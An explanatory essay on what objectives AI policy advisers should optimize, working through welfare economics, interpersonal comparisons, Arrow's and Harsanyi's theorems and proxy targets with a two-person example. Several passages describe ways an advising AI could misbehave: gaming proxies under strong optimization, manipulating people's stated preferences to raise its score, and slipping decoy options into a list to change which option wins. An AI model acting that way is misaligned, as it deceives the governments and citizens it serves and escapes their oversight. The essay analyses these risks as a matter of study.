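# Measurable proxies or unobservable welfare: what AI systems that advise societies should optimize

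## What an AI policy adviser could be told to aim at

An AI policy adviser is a computer system that helps a government choose between policies. It may collect evidence, predict what each policy would do, or recommend one. British officials already use such systems to collect evidence. Nesta, an innovation foundation, built a tool named Policy Atlas that finds and summarises research, and tried it with about fifty officials, most at the health department and the rest at the Cabinet Office. *What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?* (Policy Atlas and Kanders, 2026) reports that one researcher at the department found the right evidence much faster with the tool, but needed as long as before to understand and weigh it.

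Recommending a policy requires both evidence and a standard for what counts as better for a society. Economists have argued over such standards for about a century in the field of welfare economics. AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, ask what happens when a capable machine pursues such a standard far more intensively than any official would.

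### Why a ranking needs an objective

Even an accurate forecast that a clinic will shorten illnesses and a road will shorten journeys doesn't settle which one a town should build. To recommend one, an AI system needs an objective, which is a rule for ranking options by their predicted effects. Designers can specify this objective, but if they don't, the system will still rank options by whatever priorities it acquired in training.

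Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, asked four language models, all since superseded, to divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany among twelve areas. The prompt described each country's problems but gave no standard for weighing them. Over 48 runs, the models allocated an average of about 15 percent to pensions, while European countries devote 40 to 45 percent of social spending to them. The models gave housing about four times its actual share. The prompt mentioned housing shortages, which may explain part of the tilt, but it also mentioned ageing populations. The allocations showed stable priorities that the prompt hadn't asked for. Those priorities weren't necessarily wrong, since an existing budget doesn't show what a society ought to spend.

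*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found a different bias when 20 language models assigned tasks to twelve smaller language models of unequal ability. Each task counted as a benefit to the model that received it. Most of the 20 favoured total output over equal shares, and all of them spread the tasks less evenly than random assignment did. Threats or temptations in the prompt could push the same models towards equality, so such priorities may also change when someone else words the prompt.

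The technology does not supply the missing standard either. Leam (2026) reports in *AI archetypes for policy analysis* that Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle tried four ways of having AI analyse 63 United Nations texts and found no technical criterion for choosing between them, even though the choice was only about how to read documents.

### Two people and three programmes

In a society of two people, Ana earns 10,000 dollars a year and Ben earns 100,000. Their government asks an AI adviser to rank three programmes it is considering.

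| Programme | Effect on Ana | Effect on Ben |
|---|---|---|
| A, a clinic | Worth as much to her as 600 dollars more a year | None |
| B, a road | None | Worth 2,000 dollars a year to him |
| C, a mine | Forced removal from her home, as bad for her as losing 3,000 dollars a year | 10,000 dollars more a year |

The figure of 600 means that Ana would be exactly as well off with the clinic as with 600 dollars of extra income. Each number in the table measures the difference a programme makes to one person's life, so the numbers don't show whether 600 dollars do more for Ana than 2,000 do for Ben.

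A real adviser would also know far less than the table contains. It could find the two incomes and Ben's earnings from the mine in tax records, but no statistic measures what a clinic is worth to one patient or how bad an eviction is for the person evicted.

### Welfare, and the numbers that stand for it

Welfare, or well-being, is how well a person's life goes for that person. Philosophers disagree about what it consists of, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry sorts their theories into three families. Hedonists think welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists think it is getting what one wants, and objective-list theorists think certain things, such as friendship or knowledge, are good for people in themselves. An adviser would soon face this disagreement. A hedonist asks how much pain the clinic spares Ana, and a desire theorist asks whether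 she wants the clinic. Someone with health on their objective list would count her better health even if she neither noticed it nor asked for it.

A utility function is a set of numbers that represents a person's preferences or welfare, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Suppose 3, 2 and 1 represent how good the clinic, the road and the mine are for Ana. The numbers 300, 2 and 1 put the programmes in the same order. If only the order carries meaning, the two sets contain the same information and the large gap in the second means nothing. If the sizes of the gaps also carry meaning, the second set represents the clinic as far better for Ana than the road or the mine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* entry notes that multiplying everybody's numbers by ten may be no more of a change than switching from centimetres to inches.

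Weighing Ana's numbers against Ben's requires an interpersonal comparison, a judgement that one person is better off than another or gains more than another loses. These judgements are hard because nobody can observe two people's welfare on a common scale.

A social welfare function ranks social outcomes using information about the individuals in them. The utilitarian function adds up everyone's utility with equal weight, while one named after the philosopher John Rawls depends only on the utility of the worst-off person. Choosing between them is a moral decision, and it is unclear who should make it. The economist Paul Samuelson assigned it to society and left economists to work out the consequences. Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, points out that society has never specified a function precisely enough to use, so economists make up plausible ones themselves, and sometimes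 pick ones that justify the policies they already favour. Whoever designs an AI adviser will also have to choose a function without a precise one from society, and will be tempted to pick one that supports their own policy preferences.

Welfarism is the view that outcomes should be ranked only by the welfare of the individuals in them. Amartya Sen, the economist who coined the word, thought the view very restrictive. Manski finds that puzzling because, he argues, utility can depend on anything a person cares about, including justice and equality. If Ben minds Ana's eviction, his utility function can reflect that. This answers part of the objection. But if Ben doesn't mind, a welfarist rule counts only Ana's loss. It would treat an equal loss from a bad harvest the same way, because it gives no separate weight to the fact that somebody forced her out.

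### Proxies and optimizers

Governments cannot observe welfare, so they mostly steer by proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for a goal. New Zealand, for example, set its hospitals a six-hour target for emergency departments. *Beyond Targets*, a commentary on that policy, explains that the aim was to prevent inappropriately long waits, not to have every patient wait six hours. Such gaps between a proxy and its goal are hard to avoid. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* traces them partly to limits on time and money. Journal editors would like to know whether a study will replicate before they accept it, but that information arrives years too late for them and for the hiring committees that count publications.

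How much the gap between a proxy and welfare matters depends on who is using the proxy. An optimizer is a system that searches many options for the one that scores highest on its objective. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) adds the condition that the system must explicitly represent the objective inside itself. By that definition, a person designing a bottle cap is an optimizer, and so is a program that searches through plans. It is less clear whether a language model qualifies, although *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that such models have preferences coherent enough for a utility function to describe. For policy advice, what matters in practice is optimization pressure, meaning how hard the system searches. An adviser that drafts and scores ten million variants of each of three programmes exerts far more pressure than one that only compares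 the three. It is also far more likely to run into Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once people or machines make it a target.

### Candidate targets

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) lists things an AI system serving one person could follow: instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests or values. The options for an adviser to a whole society are somewhat different.

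An AI policy adviser could aim at summed welfare, estimating how much each programme adds to or takes from each person's life and recommending the one with the largest total. This aims directly at what most people think matters, but it requires numbers that nobody can observe. The adviser could instead use revealed preference, the ranking of options inferred from what a person chooses. Choices leave records, but they also depend on what people can afford, and Ana cannot afford much on 10,000 dollars a year.

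Capability indicators come from Sen's work. A functioning is something a person is or does, such as being healthy, and a capability is the real freedom to achieve functionings. An adviser with this target would try to raise measures such as life expectancy or years of schooling, on the theory that they track what people can do with their lives.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) takes up Sen's idea but drops the list of indicators. It proposes that an AI system increase human power, measured by how many different goals a person could reach and how reliably. The system never tries to learn which goals Ana has, but it does need a model of how people behave when they pursue a given goal.

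Unlike all of these, a rights constraint rules out some actions no matter how much good they would do. A right against forced removal from one's home would rule out the mine before the options were compared. It would not help choose between the clinic and the road, so an adviser that relied only on rights could not finish its ranking. According to Manski, philosophers usually solve this by discarding the impermissible policies and then comparing the consequences of the rest.

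### Whose goals

All of these targets assume that the adviser should serve everyone, but an AI system's operator may want something else. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish direct alignment from social alignment. A system is directly aligned if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, regardless of its effects on other people. It is socially aligned if it pursues goals consistent with those of society, taking into account the welfare of everybody it affects.

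Their examples are about ordinary software. Ted wants a program that screens job applicants without racial bias, so he removes race from the data, but the program infers race from names and addresses and discriminates anyway. This is a failure of direct alignment, because Ted did not get what he wanted. Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network, and keeps running it after he learns that it increases political polarization. His system does what he asks but fails at social alignment, because it harms people who never agreed to it and are not compensated, which economists call an externality.

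Ana's eviction is an externality too. If the mining company ran the adviser, the system could be perfectly aligned with the company without counting her loss. A public operator reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it, because a minister may care more about the next election than about Ana or Ben.

Korinek and Balwit then define a benchmark for complete success, which they call ideal social alignment. They assume that society has complete preferences, so that it can rank any relevant option against any other, and that society itself creates, operates and controls the system. Social alignment then reduces to direct alignment with society as the operator, and a social welfare function can score every option. They do not expect to see this in practice, because people disagree and no general method turns their separate rankings into one coherent social ranking unless a single person dictates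 it. They warn that even a perfect altruist who controls the system becomes a dictator once the society he has in mind differs from the real one.

Much AI research makes a similar assumption about aggregation. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes the common view that a system serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences, and that a system serving many should satisfy their aggregate preferences. The difficulty lies in the second claim.

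Korinek and Balwit fall back on a partial ordering, in which society may agree that one option beats two others without agreeing on how those two compare. They define a socially aligned system as one that never contradicts the rankings people agree on, and they count human rights as a common way of writing such agreement down. An awkward consequence is that the more a society disagrees, the less a system has to do to count as aligned with it. Korinek and Balwit leave the contested choices to governance, meaning the institutions that settle conflicts and set norms. That seems right, but it gives an adviser very little guidance on clinics and roads.

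### What "safer" means

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, the first version of Heitzig and Potham's (2025) proposal, offered a "cautious assessment" that their target might be safer than objectives based directly on utility. This claim is hard to judge until "safer" is defined, and four properties of a target matter here.

One consideration in choosing a target is how bad the outcome gets under strong optimization. Gabriel notes that a proxy can be almost right and still have an optimum that is disastrous by the true objective. A hospital under mild pressure to meet a waiting-time target might hire more nurses. A system searching through every way to meet the target would also find that it could move patients to a corridor where their waiting time isn't counted. A target's performance in everyday use is therefore weak evidence of what would happen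 under strong optimization.

Another is how easily the system can manipulate its own evidence. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán cite experiments in which people divided a budget among four areas of government before and after talking to a politically slanted language model. Their allocations moved towards the model's slant, even when they had started with different views. An adviser that aims to satisfy people's stated preferences could thus raise its score by changing those preferences. Death rates are harder to change by persuasion, although a system with influence over who records them could still distort the figures.

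The choice of target also affects whether outsiders can check the result. An auditor can recount school enrolments, but has much less to work with when given an estimate of Ana's total welfare from inside a large model. Even when a number is transparent, outsiders can check only the arithmetic. Shi and colleagues score their models by multiplying a measure of equality by a measure of return on cost. Anyone can redo the multiplication, but no calculation will show that multiplying is the right way to trade one against the other.

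The last property is whether people can correct errors, which depends on when they discover them and what they can still undo. *How AI can transform policymaking* (Gilbert, 2026) describes a British probation reform that went wrong with no AI involved. In 2014 the Ministry of Justice gave low-risk and medium-risk cases to 21 private companies and paid them partly by results, without first running a pilot. Data on reoffending took two years to arrive, and officials could not attribute it to any one company. The share of offenders who reoffended fell slightly, which alone would have suggested an improvement, but the number of new offences per reoffender rose by 22 percent. Ending the contracts early cost taxpayers a further £467 million.

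A contract can at least be ended with money, but a mine may leave Ana with no home to return to. Heitzig and Potham argue that a system that aims to increase human power would have reason to avoid irreversible changes and to accept correction, though so far they have derived this only from stylized situations.

These properties can pull against each other. A waiting time is easy for outsiders to check and, as the corridor suggests, easy to game.

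Caution also deprives people of benefits. Gabriel writes that an AI system could be safe and reliable and "still a long way from what is best". An adviser that never recommends anything avoids evicting Ana but also never builds her a clinic. If it stays silent wherever people disagree, and Ben objects to the clinic, Ana goes without something worth 600 dollars a year to her, and nobody will investigate why.

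## Welfare and the comparison of one person's gain with another's loss

To rank the clinic against the road by welfare, an adviser has to judge whether 600 dollars do more for Ana than 2,000 do for Ben. British economists of the 1920s thought they could answer such questions in general. They reasoned that the more income a person has, the less an extra pound is worth to that person, so a pound must be worth less to the rich than to the poor. Moving money from rich to poor would therefore raise total welfare, provided the transfer didn't reduce production much. Lionel Robbins, then a young professor at the London School of Economics, thought this argument moved without justification from one person at different incomes to a comparison between different people.

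### Robbins's objection

Robbins (1932) accepted the premise about how one person values successive pounds. Whether Ana prefers one thing to another at given prices is a factual question, and observers who disagree can ask her or watch what she buys. He could find no such test for whether a person with £1,000 a year gets more satisfaction than a person with £2,000. Each might claim to have more, but neither can look into the other's mind, and measuring the state of their blood "would be a test of blood, not satisfaction". The argument for redistribution moves from the premise about one person to a claim about two people, and the premise does not support that step.

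Robbins knew that people compare one person's satisfaction with another's every day, but he thought these comparisons rested on convention. People in Western democracies agree to assume that equal incomes give equal satisfaction to people in similar circumstances. Suppose a visitor from another civilisation insisted that members of his caste got ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of an inferior caste. His hosts could call the claim hateful, Robbins wrote, but they couldn't show that it was wrong. He therefore classed the comparison as "essentially normative", a value judgement with no place in pure science. He added that even proof that a policy increases total satisfaction wouldn't show that a government ought to adopt it.

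Academic reviewers mostly disliked the book, according to Scarantino's *On the Role of Values in Economic Science*, but the profession soon moved toward Robbins's view. In 1939 John Hicks and Nicholas Kaldor, who had both belonged to his circle in London, launched a "New Welfare Economics" that did without interpersonal comparisons. An economist who gives up these comparisons can still use the Pareto principle, by which one option is better than another if everybody prefers it. But the principle can't rank the clinic, the road and the mine, because Ana prefers them in that order and Ben in the reverse order, so they disagree about every pair.

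Robbins didn't want economists to stop there. Mises Wire's *The Problem of Measuring the Utility Gained from Taxes* quotes at length from his 1938 reply to the economist Roy Harrod. In it, Robbins described his politics as "provisional utilitarianism" and found political calculations that don't treat people as equals "morally revolting" in most cases. He asked only that economists who conclude that a policy raises social welfare state their assumption that people have an equal capacity for satisfaction. The Mises Institute, which runs the site, belongs to a school that rejects interpersonal comparisons outright, so it had little reason to make Robbins sound milder than he was. In the reply, reprinted as Robbins (1997), *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, he calls the practical implications of the dispute "very slender".

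On Robbins's view, an AI adviser may add Ana's welfare to Ben's if it reports the exchange rate between them as an assumption that somebody chose. Some people may hope that a good enough system could discover the rate instead.

### What choices cannot settle

Economists usually get numbers for a person's utility from choices between gambles. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that if those choices are consistent in certain ways, we can assign a utility to each outcome so that the person always picks the gamble with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

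Suppose Ben is indifferent between getting the road for certain and taking a gamble with a 25 percent chance of the mine and a 75 percent chance of no programme at all. If having no programme scores 0 and the mine scores 8, the road must score 2, because a quarter of 8 is 2. Multiplying every score by ten gives the mine 80 and the road 20, which is a quarter of 80, so the new scores fit Ben's indifference equally well. Adding 5 to each of the original scores also fits, because the road and the gamble then both score 7.

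This holds for every choice he could make. If the numbers *u* represent Ben's choices, then so do *a·u + b*, for any positive *a* and any *b*, because the expected value of each gamble changes from E(*u*) to *a*·E(*u*) + *b* and the gambles stay in the same order. Ben's choices under risk therefore determine his utility function except for its unit and zero point. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, call such utilities cardinally measurable. We can compare the gaps between Ben's own numbers, and say that the mine raises his utility four times as much as the road does, but we can't meaningfully compare the size of his numbers with Ana's.

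Ana's numbers come from her own gambles. Suppose she is indifferent between no programme and a gamble with a 90 percent chance of the clinic and a 10 percent chance of the mine, which would evict her. If no programme scores 0 and the clinic scores 1, the mine scores −9. The road doesn't affect her, so it scores 0. An adviser that simply adds the two sets of numbers gets these totals:

| | Clinic | Road | Mine |
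|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's utility | 1 | 0 | −9 |
| Ben's utility | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Total | 1 | **2** | −1 |
| Total with Ben's numbers times ten | 1 | 20 | **71** |
| Total with Ana's numbers times ten | **10** | 2 | −82 |

All three totals agree with every choice Ana and Ben have ever made or could make, and each has a different winner.

More data would not narrow this down. Evidence favours one hypothesis over another only when the two make different predictions, and "Ben's numbers are 2 and 8" and "Ben's numbers are 20 and 80" predict the same behaviour in every situation. An adviser that had watched Ben's whole life would be just as uncertain between them as when it began. Greater intelligence would not help either, because even a system that could predict Ben perfectly from a few observations would predict him equally well with either pair of numbers.

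An adviser could look beyond choices to brain scans or answers to questions about happiness. These can differ between Ana and Ben in ways that their choices don't, but somebody still has to assume that the same reading means the same welfare in both, which is Robbins's point about blood. Watching how Ben treats Ana doesn't avoid the problem. If he donates to her clinic, the adviser learns how much he cares about her health compared with his other uses for the money, but not how much the clinic does for her compared with what the road does for him.

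### Arrow's theorem

Perhaps an adviser could do without the exchange rate. Voters, after all, reach decisions without anyone measuring their welfare. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow examined every possible rule that takes each person's ranking of the options and produces a ranking for society. As Nebel (2023), in *Ethics without numbers*, sets them out, Arrow wanted such a rule to meet four conditions:

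- It produces a complete and consistent ranking for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- If one option is better than another for each person, the rule ranks it higher.
- The rule ranks any two options by considering only how individuals rank those two. Arrow called this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose ranking always prevails whatever is better for the others.

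Arrow proved that when there are at least two people and three options, no rule meets all four.

The two-person case shows why the conditions conflict. Ana prefers the clinic to the road, and Ben prefers the road to the clinic. Suppose the rule sides with Ana. By independence, it must side with her whenever they disagree in this way, whatever either of them thinks of the mine. Now suppose Ana ranks the clinic first, the road second and the mine last, while Ben ranks the road first, the mine second and the clinic last. The rule puts the clinic above the road because it sides with Ana on that pair, and it puts the road above the mine because both of them do. To be consistent, it must put the clinic above the mine, although Ben disagrees. By independence, Ana then prevails whenever she prefers the clinic to the mine and Ben doesn't. Similar rankings extend her power to every other pair, which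 makes her a dictator. If the rule had sided with Ben, he would be the dictator. Calling the clinic and the road a tie doesn't help, because the same steps give Ana the clinic over the mine and then the clinic over the road, which contradicts the tie.

Much of the problem comes from the missing comparisons. In choosing between the clinic and the road, the rule can use only the fact that Ana prefers the clinic and Ben the road. It must therefore give the same result whether Ana would die without the clinic or just have a longer walk to the doctor. A person asked to settle the dispute would want to know how much was at stake for each of them, but Arrow's rules cannot use that information.

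### Which comparisons bring back which rules

Amartya Sen rebuilt Arrow's framework in 1970 so that it could include comparisons of one person's gain with another's loss. His rules start from a utility function for each person instead of only each person's ranking of the options. He defined what information the utility numbers carry by specifying which changes to them leave that information intact, as a switch from centimetres to inches does for lengths. A rule that respects the available information must rank the options the same way before and after such a change.

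Sen found that utility numbers alone don't solve Arrow's problem. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (Baccelli, 2022) quotes his remark that "cardinality alone seems to kill no dragons". The impossibility remains if each person's unit and zero can change separately, because the gaps between Ana's numbers then have meaning only relative to one another. Her gap between clinic and road is small compared with her gap between road and mine, but under independence the ranking of the clinic against the road can't depend on her number for the mine. A suitable choice of unit and zero can turn her numbers for the clinic and the road into any other two in the same order, so the rule can use only which of them she prefers.

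Comparisons between people do make a difference, and different comparisons permit different rules:

| What the numbers mean | Changes that preserve the information | Rule permitted under Arrow's other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's order of options | A separate order-preserving change for each person | Dictatorship only |
| Each person's order and relative gaps | A separate unit and zero for each person | Dictatorship only |
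| Who is better off than whom (levels) | One order-preserving change, the same for everyone | Maximin |
| Who gains more than whom (differences) | One unit for everyone, a separate zero for each person | The utilitarian sum |

Maximin, the Rawlsian rule, ranks programmes only by the welfare of the worst-off person. To apply it, an adviser must know that Ana is worse off than Ben under all three programmes, which seems likely given their incomes. Maximin then ranks the clinic first, the road second and the mine last. The adviser doesn't need to know how much Ben gains, because maximin would reject the mine however large his gain. Maximin also treats the road as no better than doing nothing, because the road does not change Ana's welfare. Blackorby and Bossert describe a modified version, leximin, which breaks such ties by the welfare of the next-worst-off person and so approves the road.

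The utilitarian sum depends on the exchange rate *w*, the number of Ana's units that one of Ben's units is worth. The clinic scores 1, the road 2*w* and the mine 8*w* − 9, so the clinic wins if *w* is below 0.5, the road wins between 0.5 and 1.5, and the mine wins above 1.5. The sum doesn't depend on who is worse off. Adding 1,000 to all of Ben's numbers would make him look far happier than Ana, but the ranking would stay the same because it wouldn't change what any programme adds to his life. Two designers could therefore agree that comparing people is possible and still need different facts about Ana and Ben.

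Baccelli notes that most social choice theorists now see dropping independence as another way out of Arrow's theorem. An adviser could then rescale each person's numbers so that the worst option scores 0 and the best scores 1, and add them. Ana's scores become 1 for the clinic, 0.9 for the road and 0 for the mine, and Ben's become 0, 0.25 and 1. The road wins with 1.15 against 1 for each of the others. But if the government takes the mine off the list, Ana's scores for the clinic and the road become 1 and 0, Ben's become 0 and 1, and the two programmes tie, so the road beat the clinic only because the mine was on the list. This is a problem if the adviser also drafts the options, because it could change the winner by adding a proposal that nobody intends to adopt. Baccelli also argues that dropping independence amounts to letting some interpersonal comparisons back in. Here the adviser in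 effect assumes that the distance from worst to best is as large for Ana as for Ben.

Nebel raises a different objection, to Sen's requirement that a rule ignore changes of scale. If everyone's numbers double, either the unit has halved or everyone's life is twice as good, and Sen's framework treats the two cases alike. Nebel replaces the numbers with the amounts of welfare they represent, so that a rule can respond to real changes, and he finds that this allows simple ways to avoid Arrow's theorem. The adviser then has more rules to choose from, but still needs a way to find out how Ana's amounts of welfare compare with Ben's.

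### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi offered what looked like a proof that a rational society must be utilitarian. He assumed three things:

- Each person's preferences between gambles satisfy expected utility theory.
- Society's preferences between gambles satisfy it too.
- If everybody is indifferent between two gambles, society is indifferent as well.

It follows that society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities. For Ana and Ben,

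*W* = *w*₁ · *u*(Ana) + *w*₂ · *u*(Ben),

plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. By the last premise, society's number for a gamble can depend only on Ana's number and Ben's. By the other two, a coin flip between two outcomes scores exactly halfway between them, for each person and also for society. A function that always turns halfway points into halfway points is a straight-line function, and with two inputs that means a weighted sum.

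*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies this to AI. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal that an AI system should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. The post replaces Harsanyi's last premise with two more intuitive ones, that the AI prefers one option to another whenever every person does, and that at least one such unanimous preference exists. It concludes that adding a separate concern for equality to the AI's objective risks producing a system that acts against everybody's wishes.

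Suppose an adviser can give Ana and Ben a utility of 4 each, or flip a coin that gives one of them 10 and the other 0. Each has an expected utility of 5 from the coin flip, so both prefer it. An adviser that judges every final outcome by its worst-off person would overrule them both, because the coin flip always leaves one of them with 0.

Still, one commenter on the post replied that when people dislike a theorem's conclusion, the right response is to ask which premise they reject. Many would reject the second premise. The economist Peter Diamond gave the classic reason in 1967. Suppose a society has a single benefit to hand out and is indifferent between giving it to Ana and giving it to Ben. If its preferences satisfy expected utility theory, it must also be indifferent between giving the benefit to either of them outright and tossing a coin for it. Yet the coin toss seems fairer because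 it gives both of them a chance. The theorem also assumes a fixed population with fixed preferences, as the post's author acknowledged after readers pointed it out, so it doesn't cover an adviser that can change what people want.

Harsanyi's premises also do not determine the weights. Multiplying Ben's numbers by ten and dividing his weight by ten leaves *W* unchanged, so "equal weights" means nothing until the units are fixed in some other way. In the version on LessWrong, even a weight of zero for Ana satisfies the premises, because a system that cares only about Ben will still prefer whatever both of them prefer. In the discussion under that post, critics raised the utility monster, an imaginary creature that gets so much more utility from resources than anyone else that a utilitarian would give it everything. A defender of the theorem answered that one could multiply the monster's utility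 function by a small coefficient. That works, but someone has to choose the coefficient based on a view of how much the monster should count, and the theorem was supposed to make such views unnecessary.

Sen and the economist John Weymark raised a deeper objection, that the theorem isn't about utilitarianism at all. Utilitarians want to add up welfare, but Harsanyi adds up numbers derived from gambles, and the two may differ. Ben's gambles give the mine a score four times that of the road. But the mine could be five times as good for him, and he could make the same choices because he is cautious about risking his welfare and wants better odds before he gambles. In that case, no weighted sum of his and Ana's gambling numbers is a sum of their welfare. A defender could define welfare as whatever the gambles measure, which would answer the objection by stipulation but still leave the weights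 missing.

### Reading comparisons off society's ranking

Mononen, in *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, argues that the missing weights are a peculiarity of Harsanyi's second premise. Without it, they can often be recovered. Mononen keeps expected utility theory for individuals but lets society depart from it when gambles involve trade-offs between people, as in Diamond's example. Society then has a whole set of possible weights, Λ, and judges each option *x* by the weights in the set that make it look worst:

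value of *x* = min over *λ* in Λ of the sum of *λᵢ* · *uᵢ*(*x*).

If the set contains a single list of weights, the rule is Harsanyi's weighted sum. If it contains every possible list, the worst case always puts all the weight on the worst-off person, so the rule is maximin.

A maximin society's preferences reveal how it compares Ana's welfare with Ben's. If Ben's situation stays fixed while Ana's improves step by step, the society counts each step as progress until she catches up with him, and gives no value to further steps. It therefore takes the two to be equally well off at the point where her gains stop counting. Repeating the exercise with Ben at a different level gives a second match, and two matches are enough to fix his unit and zero point relative to hers. A utilitarian society never reaches such a point, because it values another unit of welfare for Ana equally however well off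 she is.

Mononen proves that this works across the whole family of rules whenever the set of weights has some breadth in every direction. Equivalently, any shift of utility from one person to another must change society's verdict in at least one situation. The weights are then unique, and everyone's utilities are fixed except for the choice of a common unit and zero point. For a blend of maximin and the utilitarian average, any share of maximin above zero is enough. Only pure utilitarianism fails, which is why Mononen calls it a knife-edge case.

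The mathematics is convincing, but by "observable" Mononen means that an observer can see society's own preferences between gambles, which are assumed to be complete and consistent. Ana's and Ben's choices still don't reveal how one's gain compares with the other's loss. The method recovers the comparisons that a society, or whoever decides on its behalf, has already built into its rankings. Applied to a society run by Robbins's visitor, it would recover the tenfold difference between castes, as long as that society's ranking had the right form. An adviser could use it to work out how past laws and budgets weighed people's gains and losses against each other, and to apply those weights consistently, which might be useful. But the adviser would be learning the government's view of what Ana's losses are worth, including any habit of discounting them. The method also requires a society with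 complete preferences, which Korinek and Balwit don't expect to find. Mononen leaves open whether the approach extends to other kinds of social welfare function.

### Nero and the burning of Rome

Sen thought that the sceptics had gone too far. He asked whether, when Rome burned, the emperor Nero's gain in welfare outweighed the losses of all the other Romans. Anyone who rejects all interpersonal comparisons cannot answer. The scale of Nero's utility function is as arbitrary as Ben's, and multiplying the function by a billion is consistent with every choice Nero made. The Pareto principle doesn't settle the question either, because if Nero enjoyed the fire, not everybody was worse off.

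Almost nobody can seriously refuse to compare Nero's gain with the Romans' losses, so the example is a problem for anyone who holds that comparisons between people are meaningless. Robbins has a better reply. He could agree that the fire was a disaster, call this a value judgement that nearly everyone shares, and add that no experiment can confirm it. But he must then treat someone who sides with Nero as he treated the visitor who believed in caste, as a person with hateful values who has made no factual mistake. Many people will find that hard to believe about burning Romans. If they are right, a comparison can be true even though no experiment could test it.

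There is also some reason to think that people can make such judgements. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, observes that people compare different minds whenever they think about their own lives. A woman who says that she enjoys the piano more now than she did as a teenager is comparing her present mind with an earlier one that had different tastes and a different temperament. People who save for old age, enter therapy or try to quit smoking make similar comparisons with their future selves. Pivato argues that if people can do this at all, they can plausibly do it for some other people as well. The analogy is limited, because the woman can remember being a teenager but can't remember being another person, but it does count against the idea that comparing two minds is impossible in principle.

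Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, complained that earlier writers had considered only the two extremes, full comparability and none. He proposed allowing a range of exchange rates and accepting whatever conclusions hold across all of it. The fire is an easy case, because Nero comes out ahead only at rates that no one would defend. The case of Ana and Ben is harder, because the clinic beats the road if one of Ben's units is worth less than half of one of Ana's, and reasonable people could put the rate above or below one half.

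## Methods for putting people's welfare on one scale

Ana's and Ben's choices don't determine the exchange rate between their welfare, so an adviser that adds the two has to get the rate from somewhere else. Economists and philosophers have proposed income curves, rescaling rules, thought experiments and surveys. Each method amounts to choosing a rate, though in some the choice is hard to spot.

### A common curve for income

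The simplest method assumes that income does the same for everyone. Economists often measure its value by the logarithm, so that a 1 percent raise adds as much to a rich person's welfare as to a poor person's. The clinic takes Ana from 10,000 dollars to the equivalent of 10,600, a gain of ln(1.06), or about 0.058. The same calculation gives the other entries (totals rounded after adding):

| | Clinic | Road | Mine |
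|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +0.058 | 0 | −0.357 |
| Ben | 0 | +0.020 | +0.095 |
| Total | **+0.058** | +0.020 | −0.261 |

The clinic scores highest, and the mine scores worse than doing nothing. These scores assume that Ana and Ben are equally good at turning income into welfare. If the same proportional raise instead adds *k* times as much to Ben's welfare as to Ana's, the clinic scores 0.058, the road 0.020*k* and the mine 0.095*k* − 0.357. The clinic is then best until *k* reaches about 2.94, the road is best from there to about 4.72, and the mine is best above that. Ben would have to gain almost three times as much as Ana from the same proportional raise before another option beat the clinic, which is a lot to assume from his income alone.

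The curve also overrides Ana's own preferences. Her choices between gambles imply that the eviction was nine times as bad for her as the clinic was good, but on the curve it is only about six times as bad.

HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)*, the manual British officials must follow when they appraise spending, uses a steeper curve than the logarithm. Each income group's welfare weight is the ratio of the national median income to the group's median income, raised to the power 1.3, whereas the logarithm corresponds to a power of 1. With the Treasury's exponent, a dollar counts about 20 times as much for Ana as for Ben, so in Ben's dollars the clinic is worth about 12,000, the road 2,000 and the mine minus 50,000. Without weights the three are worth 600, 2,000 and 7,000, and the mine ranks first. The Treasury tells officials to present both sets of figures, so here a minister would see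 two opposite rankings. The clinic ranks first with any exponent above about 0.52, so the decision depends more on whether the minister uses the weighted figures than on the exact exponent.

One defence of the unweighted column is the compensation test of Kaldor and Hicks, which a policy passes if the winners could pay the losers enough to make everybody better off. The mine passes. If Ben paid Ana 4,000 dollars a year out of his 10,000, she would be 1,000 ahead and he would be 6,000 ahead, and both would prefer that to the clinic or the road. But the test doesn't require him to pay. Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, objects that using money as a stand-in for utility favours the rich, who can outbid everyone else for the policies they like. However, an adviser free to draft new options might find a version of the mine in which Ben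 does pay, and could recommend it without any exchange rate. This supports letting a system search widely, but it relies on the figure of 3,000 dollars for Ana's loss, which nobody can look up.

An AI system that optimized hard for the sum of log incomes would go wrong at the lowest incomes. The logarithm falls without limit as income approaches zero, so raising one person's recorded income from 1 dollar to 1,000 adds 6.9 to the total, as much as raising another person's from 10,000 to 10 million. The system would therefore concentrate on recorded incomes near zero. Some of these belong to destitute people, but others belong to students with wealthy parents, business owners after a bad year, or people with a typing error in their tax file. Designers could treat every income below some floor as equal to the floor, but they would have to choose the floor.

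### The utility monster, and rules that cap influence

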